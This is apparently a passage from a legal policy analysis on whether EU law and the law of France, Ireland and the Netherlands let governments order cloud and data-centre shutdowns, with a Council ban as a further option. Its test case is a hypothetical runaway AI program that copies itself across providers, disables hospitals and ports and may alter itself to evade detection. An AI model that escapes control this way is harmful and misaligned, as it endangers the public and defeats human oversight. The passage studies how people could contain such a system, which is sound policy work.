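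The government did not use the 1955 law's power over online services because its reasons for the block were unrelated to terrorism. In the proceedings that followed, it told the Conseil d'État that it had based the decision exclusively on the theory of exceptional circumstances. Associations and residents asked an urgent-applications judge to lift the block. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* explains that the judge refused because they had not shown that the block had immediate and concrete consequences for them.

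French courts developed the theory during the First World War. It allows the authorities to exceed their normal powers when particularly serious events disrupt public order or the working of the state, or immediately threaten people's health or access to essential services. The authorities can do so only if existing law offers no way to deal with the situation and the measure is indispensable. A judge can review all of this afterwards.

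The full judgment, Conseil d'État's *Décision du 1er avril 2025* (2025), confirmed that the government can use the theory alongside a state of emergency if neither the emergency law nor ordinary law is enough. The court added that only a statute can normally authorise officials to shut off an online communication service, because of the effect on free expression, privacy and business. In exceptional circumstances they may do so without a statute, under three conditions that the court also set out in *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access*:

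- The suspension must be indispensable for dealing with particularly serious events.
- No technical alternative that restricts rights less may be immediately available.
- The suspension may last only as long as it takes to find and apply such an alternative.

The court accepted that the riots were exceptional, that TikTok could make them worse, and that the prime minister was entitled to order a provisional block because no milder technical means was immediately available. But the prime minister had blocked TikTok entirely for an indefinite period, linked only to the continuing unrest. The order did not provide for the block to end once a less drastic measure, such as disabling some of TikTok's functions, became possible. The court therefore found the order disproportionate and annulled it, ten months after the block had ended. The state had to pay €3,000 to each of two associations and to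 the group of residents.

The digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net argued that human-rights treaties allow restrictions on expression only where the law provides for them. The court replied that its own long-established case law was foreseeable enough to count as law. heise online's *Without a law* criticises that answer because neither the government nor the judges had found a statute that covered the block. The objection has force, because under this doctrine a company learns what the government was allowed to order only when a court rules on it.

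The theory is not limited to social networks, so a French prime minister could try to use it against a data centre. If a program running there was disabling hospitals, it would threaten access to essential services, one of the dangers the court listed. The government would then have to explain why requisition, the 2013 law and any NIS2 powers were not enough, which becomes harder as France adds emergency statutes.

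The judgment also suggests that an order to disconnect a region would avoid the mistake of May 2024 if it lasted 48 hours and could be renewed only while the provider was still unable to isolate the infected accounts. The order would still need strong evidence, because a cloud region may host newspapers and public services as well as the program, and disconnecting it could restrict expression more than blocking one app did.

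The case is strongest as a precedent for how quickly a state can block a service. The block in New Caledonia took effect about a day after the decision in Paris. However, New Caledonia had only one mobile operator, and the block stopped people from reaching TikTok but left TikTok's servers running.

### Ireland and the Netherlands

Ireland cannot use NIS2's enforcement powers until its cybersecurity bill becomes law. The emergency clause in the Irish constitution would not cover a runaway AI system in the meantime, because it protects only laws passed in time of war or armed rebellion.

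The state could instead ask the High Court for an injunction, which a judge can grant within hours and without first hearing the other side. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, the Irish health service obtained an order that prohibited the unknown attackers from using or publishing its stolen data. An order requiring a cloud provider to disconnect machines would go further. The state would have to show that someone was breaching a legal right or duty and that the provider's help was needed to stop it. This is easier to show when an account has been hijacked than when it has been rented.

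The Netherlands has more powers it could use, even without a request from Luxembourg under NIS2. The emergency law that the Dutch minister used at Nexperia concerns goods, so it is poorly suited to server time, but Dutch mayors have a much older and broader power. Article 175 of the Municipalities Act lets a mayor give any order they consider necessary to maintain public order or limit danger during serious disorder or a disaster, or when there is serious reason to fear either. The mayor may depart from ordinary legislation, but not from the constitution. If a crisis goes beyond one municipality, the chair of the regional safety authority takes over the power.

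As worded, Article 175 would let the mayor of Amsterdam order a data centre to cut the power to a cloud provider's racks, wherever the provider was based. An operator could object that the article is meant for riots and floods, and that a program attacking computers in other countries does not endanger Amsterdam. The mayor would have a much stronger case if the program had disabled the city's hospitals.

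### Which powers could work within hours

Only the laws transposing NIS2 are clearly written for cloud and data-centre services. Italy's decree covers the equipment these services use but does not name the services. The other powers come from telecoms regulation, rules on online content or general public-order law, and a government would have to persuade a court that those powers extend to a customer's program.

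| Power | Written for | Who decides | Could it stop machines within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: deactivation | Networks and systems whose vulnerability threatens national security | Prime minister, after a resolution by a committee of ministers | Probably |
| Spain: takeover | Public telecoms networks and services | Government, with a court check afterwards | Only telecoms equipment |
| Spain: Law 34/2002 | Online services and their intermediaries | The body protecting the interest at stake, sometimes with a judge | Possibly, if no judge is needed or one acts quickly |
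| Poland: protective order | Critical cybersecurity incidents | Digital affairs minister | Probably, once a response team has classified the incident |
| Germany: BSI order | Companies covered by NIS2 | BSI | Probably, for hijacked accounts at a provider under German jurisdiction |
| France: requisition | Threats to public order | Prefect | Probably, if the prefect's usual means are not enough |
| France: exceptional circumstances | Emergencies that existing law cannot handle | Prime minister, in the TikTok case | Possibly, under strict conditions |
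| Netherlands: NIS2 enforcement | Companies covered by NIS2 | Minister of Economic Affairs | Yes for a Dutch operator in breach; a foreign cloud provider requires a request |
| Netherlands: emergency order | Disorder and disasters | Mayor or regional chair | Possibly, for machines in the area |

No government appears to have publicly used any of these powers to switch off a cloud region or a data centre. In the test case, if Luxembourg was slow to respond, the Dutch authorities could reach the machines in the Netherlands in at least two ways, through the building's operator under NIS2 or through an emergency order. For the copies in Ireland, officials would have to persuade either the provider or a judge.

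## How far does national security free a state from EU law?

When a member state orders a data centre to disconnect a foreign company's servers, it restricts that company's right under EU law to offer services in other member states. The Court of Justice has several times rejected the argument that EU law does not apply because national security is a state's own affair. A state may restrict a service to protect its security, but it has to show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency it can usually act first and justify the order afterwards.

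### What the treaties reserve to the states

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect the member states' essential functions, including ensuring territorial integrity, maintaining law and order and safeguarding national security. Its last sentence, the national-security reservation, reads, "In particular, national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State." The member states added this sentence in the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009. It assigns responsibility for national security but does not settle what happens when a security measure conflicts with another EU rule.

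The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) contains three narrower provisions:

- Article 72 protects the states' responsibilities for law and order and internal security. It applies only to the part of the treaty on borders, asylum, immigration and cooperation between courts and police. NIS2 is an internal-market law, so Article 72 does not directly limit it.
- Under Article 346, a state need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. It may also take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material. Commercial cloud servers are not war material, so only the rule on information is likely to matter, for instance if the Netherlands did not want to show the Commission its intelligence about a program.
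- Article 347 requires states to consult one another to keep certain national emergency measures from affecting the internal market. The emergencies are serious internal disturbances affecting law and order, war, international tension serious enough to threaten war, and duties a state has accepted to maintain peace and international security.

Article 347 seems to rest on the assumption that a state may depart from market rules in such an emergency, so a government might want to rely on it for a large shutdown. But the threshold is very high. In 1995 Francis Jacobs, an advocate general (a member of the Court of Justice who proposes how to decide cases), took "serious internal disturbances" to mean something close to a total collapse of internal security. A program that was only copying itself would fall far short of that. Some judicial control also remains even in wartime, because under Article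 348 the Commission or another state can go straight to the Court if it suspects improper use of Article 346 or 347. The Court then rules in private.

### The same wording in NIS2 and IMERA

Article 2(6) of NIS2 and Article 2(6) of IMERA contain almost the same exception for national security and other essential state functions. Both repeat the treaty's list without defining national security.

Such a clause limits only the law that contains it. The Netherlands could argue that NIS2, which puts a Luxembourg-based provider under Luxembourg's supervision, does not prevent the Netherlands from using its own emergency law in a Dutch emergency. That would answer the objection based on NIS2, but the treaty's rules on free movement of services and any other EU law on the subject would still apply.

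Two further exceptions in the EU's NIS2 directive can reduce an authority's powers. The directive does not apply to public bodies working in national security, defence or law enforcement. A state may also exempt a company that serves only those bodies from the duties to manage risks and report incidents, and NIS2's enforcement measures then no longer cover those services. For example, a cloud provider might run a separate region solely for the Dutch defence ministry, under an exemption from the Netherlands. If a program got into that region, the competent authority could not give a binding instruction under NIS2, and the government would need another law to do so.

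### Outside EU law, or inside it with a good excuse?

Governments that want security measures to fall outside EU law rely on the word "sole". They argue that if judges in Luxembourg could declare a security measure unnecessary, the state would be sharing the responsibility with them. Those judges do not run intelligence services, and voters cannot remove them if an attack succeeds. The British government and several others made a version of this argument in *Privacy International*, a surveillance case the Court decided in October 2020.

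The opposing view is that a state can be solely responsible for its security, choosing its own aims and means, and still have to respect the rights it has agreed to give companies and people from other member states. Otherwise, any government could avoid an inconvenient rule by calling its measure a security measure. The structure of the treaties also supports this view, because the limited exceptions for arms and war in Articles 346 and 347 would be almost pointless if Article 4(2) already removed everything to do with security from EU law.

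The Court has taken the second view. In *Privacy International*, British ministers had ordered telecoms companies to send the intelligence agencies bulk data about who was communicating with whom, when and where. The Court held that a security purpose alone does not exempt a measure from EU law. The ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, applied because the companies had to process the data. The directive prohibited general and indiscriminate transmission.

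On the same day, the Court gave governments more freedom in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about French and Belgian laws that made companies store similar data about all their customers. The Court described national security as protection against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, and ranked it above other aims, including fighting crime. A state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable may therefore order such storage for a limited period, as long as a court or an independent body can review the order.

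The Court also distinguished between a state making a company act and a state acting directly. If a state intercepts communications with its own equipment, without imposing a duty on a provider, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply. A suspension order makes a company act, so it resembles the measures the Court was willing to review. France's power to enter an attacker's systems and neutralise the attack is closer to direct action. But the distinction comes from the wording of one directive, and officials who themselves disconnected a foreign provider's servers would still be restricting its services.

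The refugee relocation judgment of April 2020 (C-715/17 and two joined cases) dealt with Article 72. EU ministers had decided in 2015 to relocate asylum seekers from Italy and Greece, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic took in almost none. Poland and Hungary argued that their responsibility for law and order allowed them to disregard the decisions. The Court replied that the treaties' security exceptions cover exceptional and clearly defined cases, that there is no general exception for public security, and that a state relying on Article 72 must prove that this is necessary. The decisions already let a state refuse an individual applicant who was a danger, but they did not let it refuse everyone without looking at individual cases.

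The same reasoning would make it harder for a state to justify bypassing NIS2. A court would want to know whether the Netherlands had asked Luxembourg to make the request that would let the Dutch minister act and, if not, why there had been no time to do so.

In April 2021 the French government asked the Conseil d'État to hold that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in *La Quadrature du Net*. The Conseil d'État declined, but reserved the right to set EU law aside if applying it would leave a constitutional requirement, such as safeguarding the nation's fundamental interests, without effective protection. A government that lost a data-centre case at the Court of Justice might ask its own courts to set EU law aside on that ground.

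### Huawei equipment in Estonia

A pending case, *Elisa Eesti* (C-354/24), is closer to computing infrastructure. Estonian law requires telecoms companies to get authorisation for the hardware and software in their networks. In 2022 Elisa Eesti applied to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and the authorities classified it as high-risk. According to Courthouse News' *Huawei ban faces EU law test as adviser weighs telecom security clash*, the company could use its existing equipment only until set deadlines. It sued in Tallinn, where the court asked the Court of Justice whether such restrictions were a purely national matter.

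Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta concluded on 19 March 2026 that a state's decision to exclude equipment on national security grounds is not exempt from EU law. Her opinion, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), would allow a state to exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk to national security. The state would have to assess the specific equipment, its intended use and the associated risks rather than act on a general suspicion, and a national court would have to be able to review the decision, including its proportionality.

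MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains that, under the opinion, the EU courts cannot carry out the technical and political risk assessment themselves. The authorities must give national judges a reasonable explanation of why the risk is genuine, and the judges can use special procedures to examine sensitive information. Estonia could also rely on non-binding EU assessments that had identified Huawei as a higher risk.

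Much of this should carry over to cloud computing. Ćapeta argues that a national security rule for networks falls within the EU's telecoms code because the code requires network security. NIS2 likewise imposes security duties on cloud and data-centre providers. The argument is less certain to apply in an emergency, where the facts would differ. Estonia had assessed a manufacturer and was planning to remove equipment over several years. An official facing a program that spreads in minutes would know much less, and might be acting against a provider that nobody distrusts.

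The Court of Justice does not have to follow the opinion, and it does not appear to have ruled by early December. Other governments are waiting for the judgment. MLex (2026) reports that the Danish Ministry for Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness said in February that the case could affect Denmark's telecoms security law.

A second advocate general, Andrea Biondi, has since reached a similar conclusion about public contracts. Two companies challenged their exclusion from Lithuanian tenders, one for passenger cars and the other for railway equipment. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joined Cases C-271/25* (2026), Biondi accepts exclusions on national-security grounds as long as the state respects the principles and guarantees of EU law. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reports in *Компании могут исключаться из тендеров по соображениям нацбезопасности* (2026) that he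 would require an individual assessment, reasonably current information, a stated reason and a duration fixed for the particular case. The judgment in that case was also still pending in September.

### Acting against an online service from another state

A state can justify a suspension order in a more orderly way under the E-Commerce Directive (2000/31/EC). Under Article 3(2), an online service is regulated mainly by the state where its provider is established, and other states may not restrict it for reasons within the field the directive coordinates. Article 3(4) allows exceptions for aims that include public health and public security, and it expressly counts national security and defence as part of public security. This exception counts against the view that national security lies outside EU law.

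The E-Commerce Directive probably covers cloud computing. NIS2 classes cloud computing as a "digital service", which it defines the same way the E-Commerce Directive defines online services, as services normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the customer's individual request. NIS2 does not describe data-centre services this way, so a colocation operator probably falls outside the E-Commerce Directive and has to rely on the treaty's general rules on services. Under those rules, Articles 52 and 62 TFEU also allow restrictions for public security.

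Under Article 3(4), the measure must be necessary and proportionate. It must also concern a given service that harms one of the accepted aims, or presents a serious and grave risk of doing so. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. The state asks the provider's home state to act.
2. If the home state does nothing, or not enough, the state tells the home state and the Commission what it intends to do.
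3. It then takes the measure.

In urgent cases Article 3(5) lets the state take the measure at once, as long as it notifies the Commission and the home state in the shortest possible time and explains the urgency. The Commission must then quickly examine the measure. If it finds a breach of EU law, Article 3(6) requires it to ask the state to end the measure. If the state refuses, the Commission can sue it before the Court of Justice and ask for an interim order.

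In an emergency, a state could easily forget to give notice of a measure, and it might then be unable to enforce it. In *Airbnb Ireland* (2019), the Court held that a state could not enforce a restriction against a company if the state had failed to give the required notice beforehand. A provider would argue that the same applies to a late notice under the urgent procedure. In Ćapeta's view, however, a failure to notify under the telecoms code would not make the national rule inapplicable.

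The requirement to ask the home state first does not prevent court proceedings or criminal investigations. An Irish judge could therefore grant an injunction against a Luxembourg-based provider without waiting for Luxembourg to answer.

In *Google Ireland* (C-376/22), the Court held in November 2023 that the exception covers only measures against "a given" service, not general rules for a whole category of services. The case concerned a 2021 Austrian law that required large platforms to set up systems for reporting illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok, all based in Ireland, objected to it. If every state could impose such rules on foreign providers, supervision by the home state would have little effect.

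To contain a runaway program, the Netherlands could therefore use the exception to order one named provider to isolate its Amsterdam machines. It could not use the exception to order all cloud companies to stop renting out new servers for 12 hours, at least not companies based in other member states. It would have to address each service separately, which is slow when a program is moving between providers. Foreign providers could raise the same objection to a Polish protective order that bound many companies at once.

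### The Netherlands disconnects a provider's servers

Suppose a program running on rented cloud servers in Amsterdam has made patient records unavailable at several Dutch hospitals. The cloud provider has its main establishment in Luxembourg and keeps 40 racks in a building run by a Dutch data-centre operator. The mayor of Amsterdam, using the emergency power over public order, orders the operator to disconnect all 40 within the hour. The order is lawful only if all of the following premises are true.

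The provider would argue that the Netherlands may not act at all, because NIS2 leaves the decision to Luxembourg. The Netherlands would answer that the mayor is using a public-order power, which Article 2(6) of NIS2 preserves, and is ordering a Dutch company to act. That answer is good while hospitals are in trouble. It would be poor if the mayor's real complaint was the provider's weak security, which is Luxembourg's job to supervise.

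*The danger is serious enough.* The Netherlands does not have to prove a threat to national security, because public security and public health are also accepted reasons for restricting services. The provider might argue that a few disrupted hospitals do not destabilise a country, and under the definition in *La Quadrature du Net* it could be right. The government would therefore do better to rely on the disruption to hospitals than to claim a threat to national security.

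*The state followed the right procedure.* The provider would object that the Netherlands did not first ask Luxembourg to act. The Netherlands could rely on urgency under Article 3(5), and should notify Luxembourg and the Commission the same day. The urgency claim would fail if Luxembourg's authority had been on the phone and ready to instruct the provider within the hour. The Netherlands might also argue that disconnecting hardware in a building does not restrict an online service, since the E-Commerce Directive does not coordinate rules about physical goods. A court would probably be sceptical, because the purpose of the order is to stop what runs on the hardware.

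*The order goes no further than necessary.* The provider has its best argument here. If it can show that the program is on only six racks and that it can isolate them, the other 34 should stay connected, especially if they serve other hospitals. The mayor would need a reason to doubt this, such as signs that the program had reached the management system that controls all the racks. Even then the order should be temporary. It would be easier to defend if it lasted only until the provider proved that the racks were clean than if it set no end.

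*The provider can defend itself.* If the evidence came from the intelligence services, the Netherlands could keep some of it secret. In *Bukla (C-26/25)*, Matevžič (2026) recalls that the Court allowed this only as far as strictly necessary in its 2013 *ZZ* judgment, on the free movement of EU citizens. The person concerned must still learn the essence of the grounds. Biondi would require that the judge see the whole file even where the company cannot. Those cases concern individuals and tenders, but a provider could reasonably ask for similar treatment. Telling it which machines are infected would also help it to stop the program.

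### The courts, and the hours before they rule

The provider would go to a Dutch court, because companies cannot sue a member state before the Court of Justice. The provider would file an objection with the mayor and at the same time ask a judge at the Amsterdam District Court for interim relief.

The provider would first have to show standing, because the mayor addressed the order to the data-centre operator. Dutch administrative courts sometimes turn away a party whose only interest comes from a contract with the addressee. The provider has a stronger case for standing if it owns the servers and the order names them. The operator could also object in its own name, though it might prefer to avoid a dispute with the city over a customer's machines.

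The order would stay in force during a challenge, because under Dutch administrative law neither an objection nor an appeal suspends a decision unless a statute provides otherwise. The operator would therefore have to disconnect the racks while the provider was still preparing its case. The interim judge can suspend all or part of the order after weighing the interests on both sides and forming a provisional view of whether the order is lawful. While hospital records were still unavailable, a judge would be unlikely to let the infected racks be reconnected. After a day or two, the judge could plausibly allow the other 34 to be reconnected, on condition that the provider kept them separate.

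The judge could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, but no answer would arrive in time. The Tallinn court lodged its questions in *Elisa Eesti* on 15 May 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Tallinn Administrative Court referred questions relating to authorisation requirements*. It appears to have still been waiting for an answer more than two and a half years later. Even an expedited procedure would take months.

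The provider's more realistic remedy is money. If the order was unlawful, the provider could claim damages, and a sufficiently serious breach of EU law can make the state liable. If the order was lawful, Dutch law allows compensation for a burden that falls disproportionately on one party. Ćapeta treats a ban on using equipment as a limit on property rights rather than a deprivation of property, and would in principle grant no compensation unless the burden was disproportionately heavy. In June 2026, however, a Danish court ordered the state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET about US$12 million for the removal of Huawei equipment from its network. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that the court considered the removal to go beyond regulation.

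## Could the Council order a suspension itself?

Two treaty powers let the Council bind companies without relying on any existing emergency law. Article 122 TFEU, on economic emergencies, needs only a qualified majority. In December 2025 the Council used it to stop financial companies from returning Russian state money. Sanctions need unanimity and a foreign-policy aim, but the Council has already used them to make internet providers stop carrying Russian broadcasters. Even at its fastest, the Council has taken days to use either power, so it would be too late to stop a program's first spread. It might still be able to ban every provider in the EU from running the program afterwards.

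### Economic emergencies under Article 122

Article 122(1) lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", particularly when certain products, such as energy, are in very short supply. The Council needs a Commission proposal but does not have to declare emergency mode under IMERA first. Parliament has no vote. According to Finabel (2026), a cooperation body for European armies, Parliament's internal rules have required the Commission to justify any use of the article to MEPs since July 2024.

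The article does not say what form the measures must take. The Council could presumably adopt a regulation binding every compute provider, or a decision addressed to one company. Under Article 297 TFEU, such a decision would take effect as soon as the company received it, without waiting for publication.

On 6 October 2022, the Council used Article 122 to impose a levy on the surplus profits of oil and gas companies and cap the revenues of some electricity producers. The Commission had proposed the regulation on 14 September. Exxon, which expected to pay up to $2 billion by the end of 2023, sued, arguing that a windfall tax would not remedy any energy shortage (The Irish Times, *Exxon sues EU in move to block new windfall tax*, 2022). Belgium's Constitutional Court later asked the Court of Justice whether Article 122(1) could be the legal basis for the levy (Official Journal of the European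 Union, *Sprawa C-358/24*, 2024). The regulation was still being litigated in July 2026, when an advocate general gave an opinion on the revenue cap (Rantos, *2Valorise Ham NV et al v Ministerraad*, 2026).

The Council adopted the 2025 defence loans, known as SAFE, on 27 May, about ten weeks after they were proposed. The loans are voluntary for member states and impose no obligations on companies. Parliament objected to being left out and sued the Council in August 2025, but asked the Court to keep the loans in effect until it ruled, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. The case was still open in spring 2026. In *The European Parliament’s Challenge to SAFE*, Chieze expects the Court to uphold the regulation but also sees a risk that emergency procedures are becoming normal.

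The decision on Russian assets comes closest to a suspension order. *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the Russian central bank's assets. Most of the assets held in the EU are at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The regulation also requires financial companies to manage the resulting cash separately and report what they hold. The Commission proposed it on 3 December 2025, the Council adopted it on 12 December and it took effect on 14 December. Slovakia and Hungary voted against it but could not block it (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

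The regulation sets no fines, so penalties have to come from national law. It protects companies that obey it by barring the Russian state, its central bank and anyone acting for them from enforcing claims for compensation. A cloud provider that had to close a region would want the same protection against its customers. But barring a claim by a customer such as a hospital would be much harder to justify than barring one by the Russian central bank.

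In early 2026, the central bank challenged the regulation in case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026), and Hungary brought its own action (Austrian Parliament, *Case C-186/26 (Hungary v. Council)*, 2026). The Commission has expressed full confidence in the regulation (Jurist, *Bank of Russia challenges European Commission over frozen assets*). Cases like these normally take well over a year, and the regulation applies in the meantime unless a judge suspends it.

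### Is stopping a program an economic measure?

The December regulation is the best precedent for concluding that the Council could order a suspension. The Council reasoned that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage and cyberattacks in the EU, and that these would cause uncertainty, higher public spending and lower growth. If a ban on moving money counts as economic because of what the owner might do with it, a ban on running a program that is disabling ports and payment systems should count too, especially since the link between the danger and the economic damage would be more direct.

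That argument depends on the regulation surviving in court. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the Council was really making foreign policy and exceeded the powers conferred on the EU. A shutdown order could face a similar objection, that it is a public-safety measure with economic side effects. Almost every serious danger costs money, so if cost were enough to justify using Article 122, the Council could regulate nearly anything by majority vote and without Parliament.

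The strength of the Council's case would depend largely on what the program had done. The case would be good if the program had disrupted trade in several countries and the ban would help restore it. It would be weak if the program was only copying itself, because any economic difficulty would still be only a prediction. It would be weakest for a model that was quietly designing a pathogen on lawfully rented servers, although that could be the most dangerous of the three. NIS2 has a similar gap.

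A provider could also extend Exxon's argument that the levy would not produce any more energy, by arguing that closing cloud regions would reduce the supply of computing. The Council could answer that supply problems are only the article's main example, and that a short closure may prevent a longer outage. This answer is stronger for a ban on one program than for the closure of a whole region.

Parliament might have the most persuasive complaint. When Parliament and the Council negotiated IMERA, they gave the Commission no power to stop a service. If the Council then created such a power alone, Parliament could say the Council was bypassing the legislature. That complaint would be weak against a two-week ban but strong against a permanent system for shutting down data centres.

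### The ban on RT and Sputnik

Sanctions take two steps. The Council first adopts a foreign-policy decision under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires unanimity, although a government can abstain without blocking it. The Council then adopts a regulation under Article 215 TFEU to bind companies. The Commission and the High Representative, who runs EU foreign policy, jointly propose this regulation, and the Council needs only a qualified majority to adopt it. The Council only has to inform Parliament.

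Both steps took place on the same day in 2022. The dates below come from the EU General Court's judgment in *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022).

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Russia invades Ukraine, and EU leaders demand that it stop its disinformation campaign |
| 1 March | The Council bans the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik |
| 8 March | RT France sues and asks for the ban to be suspended |
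| 30 March | The court refuses to suspend the ban |
| 10 June | The court hears the case |
| 27 July | The court dismisses it |

The regulation prohibits "operators" from broadcasting the listed channels' content, or from enabling or facilitating its broadcast by any means, and expressly mentions internet service providers. It also suspends the channels' licences and distribution contracts. A cloud company that streamed RT's programmes from its servers would very likely be an operator, so the ban already works like an order to suspend services to one kind of customer.

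RT France argued that only the French media regulator could punish it for its content. The General Court replied that a national regulator's powers do not limit the EU's foreign-policy powers, and that no national regulator could have produced an immediate and uniform ban across the EU. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider could not defeat a sanction by arguing that Luxembourg supervises it under NIS2.

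RT France also complained that the Council had not heard it before imposing the ban. EU courts already allowed the Council to freeze a person's money without warning, because otherwise the person could move it. The General Court extended this exception to the broadcasting ban because war had just broken out, the Council had to act with the utmost urgency, and a delay could have made the ban ineffective. A program that spreads in minutes would seem to justify the same exception.

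Companies that have to carry out a ban get less protection than the companies it names. In *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025), the EU General Court rejected a challenge to the RT ban by three Dutch internet providers. Because the ban bound them only as members of a general category, the Council only had to describe the overall situation and the ban's general aims, rather than give reasons specific to them.

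The category of "operator" is also very wide. In *Case C-67/25* (2026), three people in Germany faced prosecution over RT videos on a website funded by donations. The Court of Justice of the EU held that an operator can be anyone responsible for making the content available, whether or not they earn money from it. Under German law, the penalty for breaking the ban is between three months and five years in prison.

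The EU ban seems to have worked better than national measures. A Berlin court ruled in June 2026 that the regional media authority had been entitled to prohibit RT's German channel. But by then the national ban hardly mattered, according to *Verbieten, sanktionieren, bestrafen* (Beetz, Lipinski and Maurer, 2026), which attributes RT's loss of relevance to the EU sanctions.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

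In July 2025 EU sanctions led Microsoft to cut off a customer outside Europe. On 18 July the EU listed Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). On 28 July Microsoft stopped Nayara's email, Teams and other products, Rediff (2025) reports. Nayara said it had lost access to its own data and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored everything at 10 a.m. on 30 July, before the hearing. The court closed the case but allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

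No official appears to have ordered Microsoft to do this. The EU had put Nayara on its sanctions list, and Microsoft had to work out what the listing meant for its services. Nayara called Microsoft's reading a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to S&P Global. The Indian court never decided whether that interpretation was right.

The case is therefore good evidence that a listing can make a cloud provider close a tenant's accounts, even if the order doesn't mention cloud services. It is poor evidence that the EU can control the suspension, because Microsoft took ten days to act and two to reverse itself, and the EU made neither decision. To keep a dangerous program off, an official would have to write an explicit prohibition, like the one on RT.

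### Why sanctions fit only some cases

Any government can veto a sanction. The veto did not prevent sanctions in the week of Russia's invasion, but those sanctions also need unanimous renewal every six months, and the Council used Article 122 for the Russian assets partly to avoid that rule. If a program came from a country with a close ally in the Council, that ally could block sanctions.

The sanction must also serve foreign policy. The target can be inside the EU, as RT France was, but in both broadcasting cases the General Court tied the ban to Russia's war. The Council could point out that, under Article 24 of the Treaty on European Union, this policy covers "all questions relating to the Union's security". This argument is reasonable when a foreign state or criminal group has released the program. If a laboratory in Paris has lost control of its model, a court would probably reject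 the argument because there is no foreign actor to put pressure on.

Finally, Article 215(2) allows measures against people, companies, groups and "non-State entities". A program is unlikely to count as any of these, so the Council would have to list somebody connected with it. If the program were running in a hospital's hijacked account, the hospital would be the victim, and listing it would freeze its money.

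The EU's sanctions regime for cyberattacks has the same problem. Under rules from 2019, the Council can freeze the assets of those responsible for serious attacks that threaten the EU from outside, and of those who help them. EU companies are then barred from supplying them with funds or economic resources, which arguably include rented servers. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/2546* amended the regime on 16 November 2026, took effect the same day and runs until 18 May 2028. Listing a known gang could close the accounts it rents in its own name, but a sanctions list is much less useful when nobody knows who started the program, or when nobody did so on purpose.

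### Solidarity, civil protection and the flexibility clause

Article 222 TFEU, the solidarity clause, requires the EU and its member states to help a state that suffers a terrorist attack or a disaster. A runaway program could well count as a man-made disaster. Under Decision 2014/415/EU, the affected government can invoke the clause once the crisis clearly exceeds what it can handle, even with the EU help already available. The Council then coordinates the response, and the Commission and the High Representative identify what the EU can contribute. Because all these duties fall on governments and EU institutions, the clause could bring specialists to Ireland but could not require a cloud provider to let them in.

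Under Article 196, on civil protection, the EU similarly supports and coordinates national disaster services, for example by sending generators to hospitals that have lost power. Parliament and the Council can pass laws for this purpose, but the article forbids them to harmonise national law, so they could not use it to give every member state the same power to shut down a data centre.

Article 352, the flexibility clause, lets the Council act where the treaties set an objective but provide no power to achieve it. A measure under it could in principle bind companies, but would require a Commission proposal, unanimity in the Council and Parliament's consent. The Commission must also alert national parliaments, and Germany's government cannot vote in favour until its parliament has passed a law approving the measure. The clause might support a permanent EU shutdown power, negotiated over months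 or years, but not an emergency order.

| Power | Vote in the Council | Parliament | Binds companies? | Speed | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 122(1) | Qualified majority | No vote | Yes | Nine days from proposal to adoption in 2025 | A shutdown is about safety, not the economy |
| Sanctions | Unanimity, then a qualified majority | Informed | Yes | Five days from the invasion to the RT ban | There may be no foreign actor to target |
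| Article 222 | Usually a qualified majority | Informed | No | No known use | It only organises help |
| Article 196 | Qualified majority | Must agree | No | Help within days; new laws take much longer | It excludes harmonisation |
| Article 352 | Unanimity | Must consent | In principle | Months at least | Too slow |

### A Council ban in the test case

Suppose the program has spread from the Luxembourg provider to a dozen other cloud companies and disabled ports and hospitals in several countries. Luxembourg's binding instruction covers only the first provider, and the Netherlands would have to address foreign online services one by one. A Council regulation could prohibit everyone in the EU from running the program or supplying it with computing capacity. The Council might need five days to adopt it if all went well.

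1. On the first day, the Commission's lawyers choose between Article 122 and sanctions while the member states' ambassadors hold an emergency meeting. With no known attacker, they would probably choose Article 122.
2. On the second and third days, the Commission adopts a proposal. Governments argue over how to define the program, whether researchers may keep copies and when the ban should end.
3. On the fourth and fifth days, translators finish the text, the Council votes, in writing if necessary, and the regulation appears in the Official Journal.

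That would match the pace of the RT ban, which was easier to draft because the Council only had to add an article to sanctions that had existed since 2014. Nine days, as with the Russian assets, is a safer estimate. A government that considered the shutdown a national matter could also slow the talks by invoking the national-security reservation. Until the Council acted, national authorities and the providers would have to contain the program.

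The ban would then be most useful against copies that reappeared. Providers would need a way to recognise the program, such as a digital fingerprint of its files, but a program that altered itself could evade a simple fingerprint. The regulation would also have to specify whether colocation operators must check their customers' machines or act only when an authority tells them where a copy is.

A provider directly affected by the regulation could challenge it at the General Court, but would have to comply in the meantime. The court took 22 days to refuse RT France's request to suspend the ban before ruling on its case.
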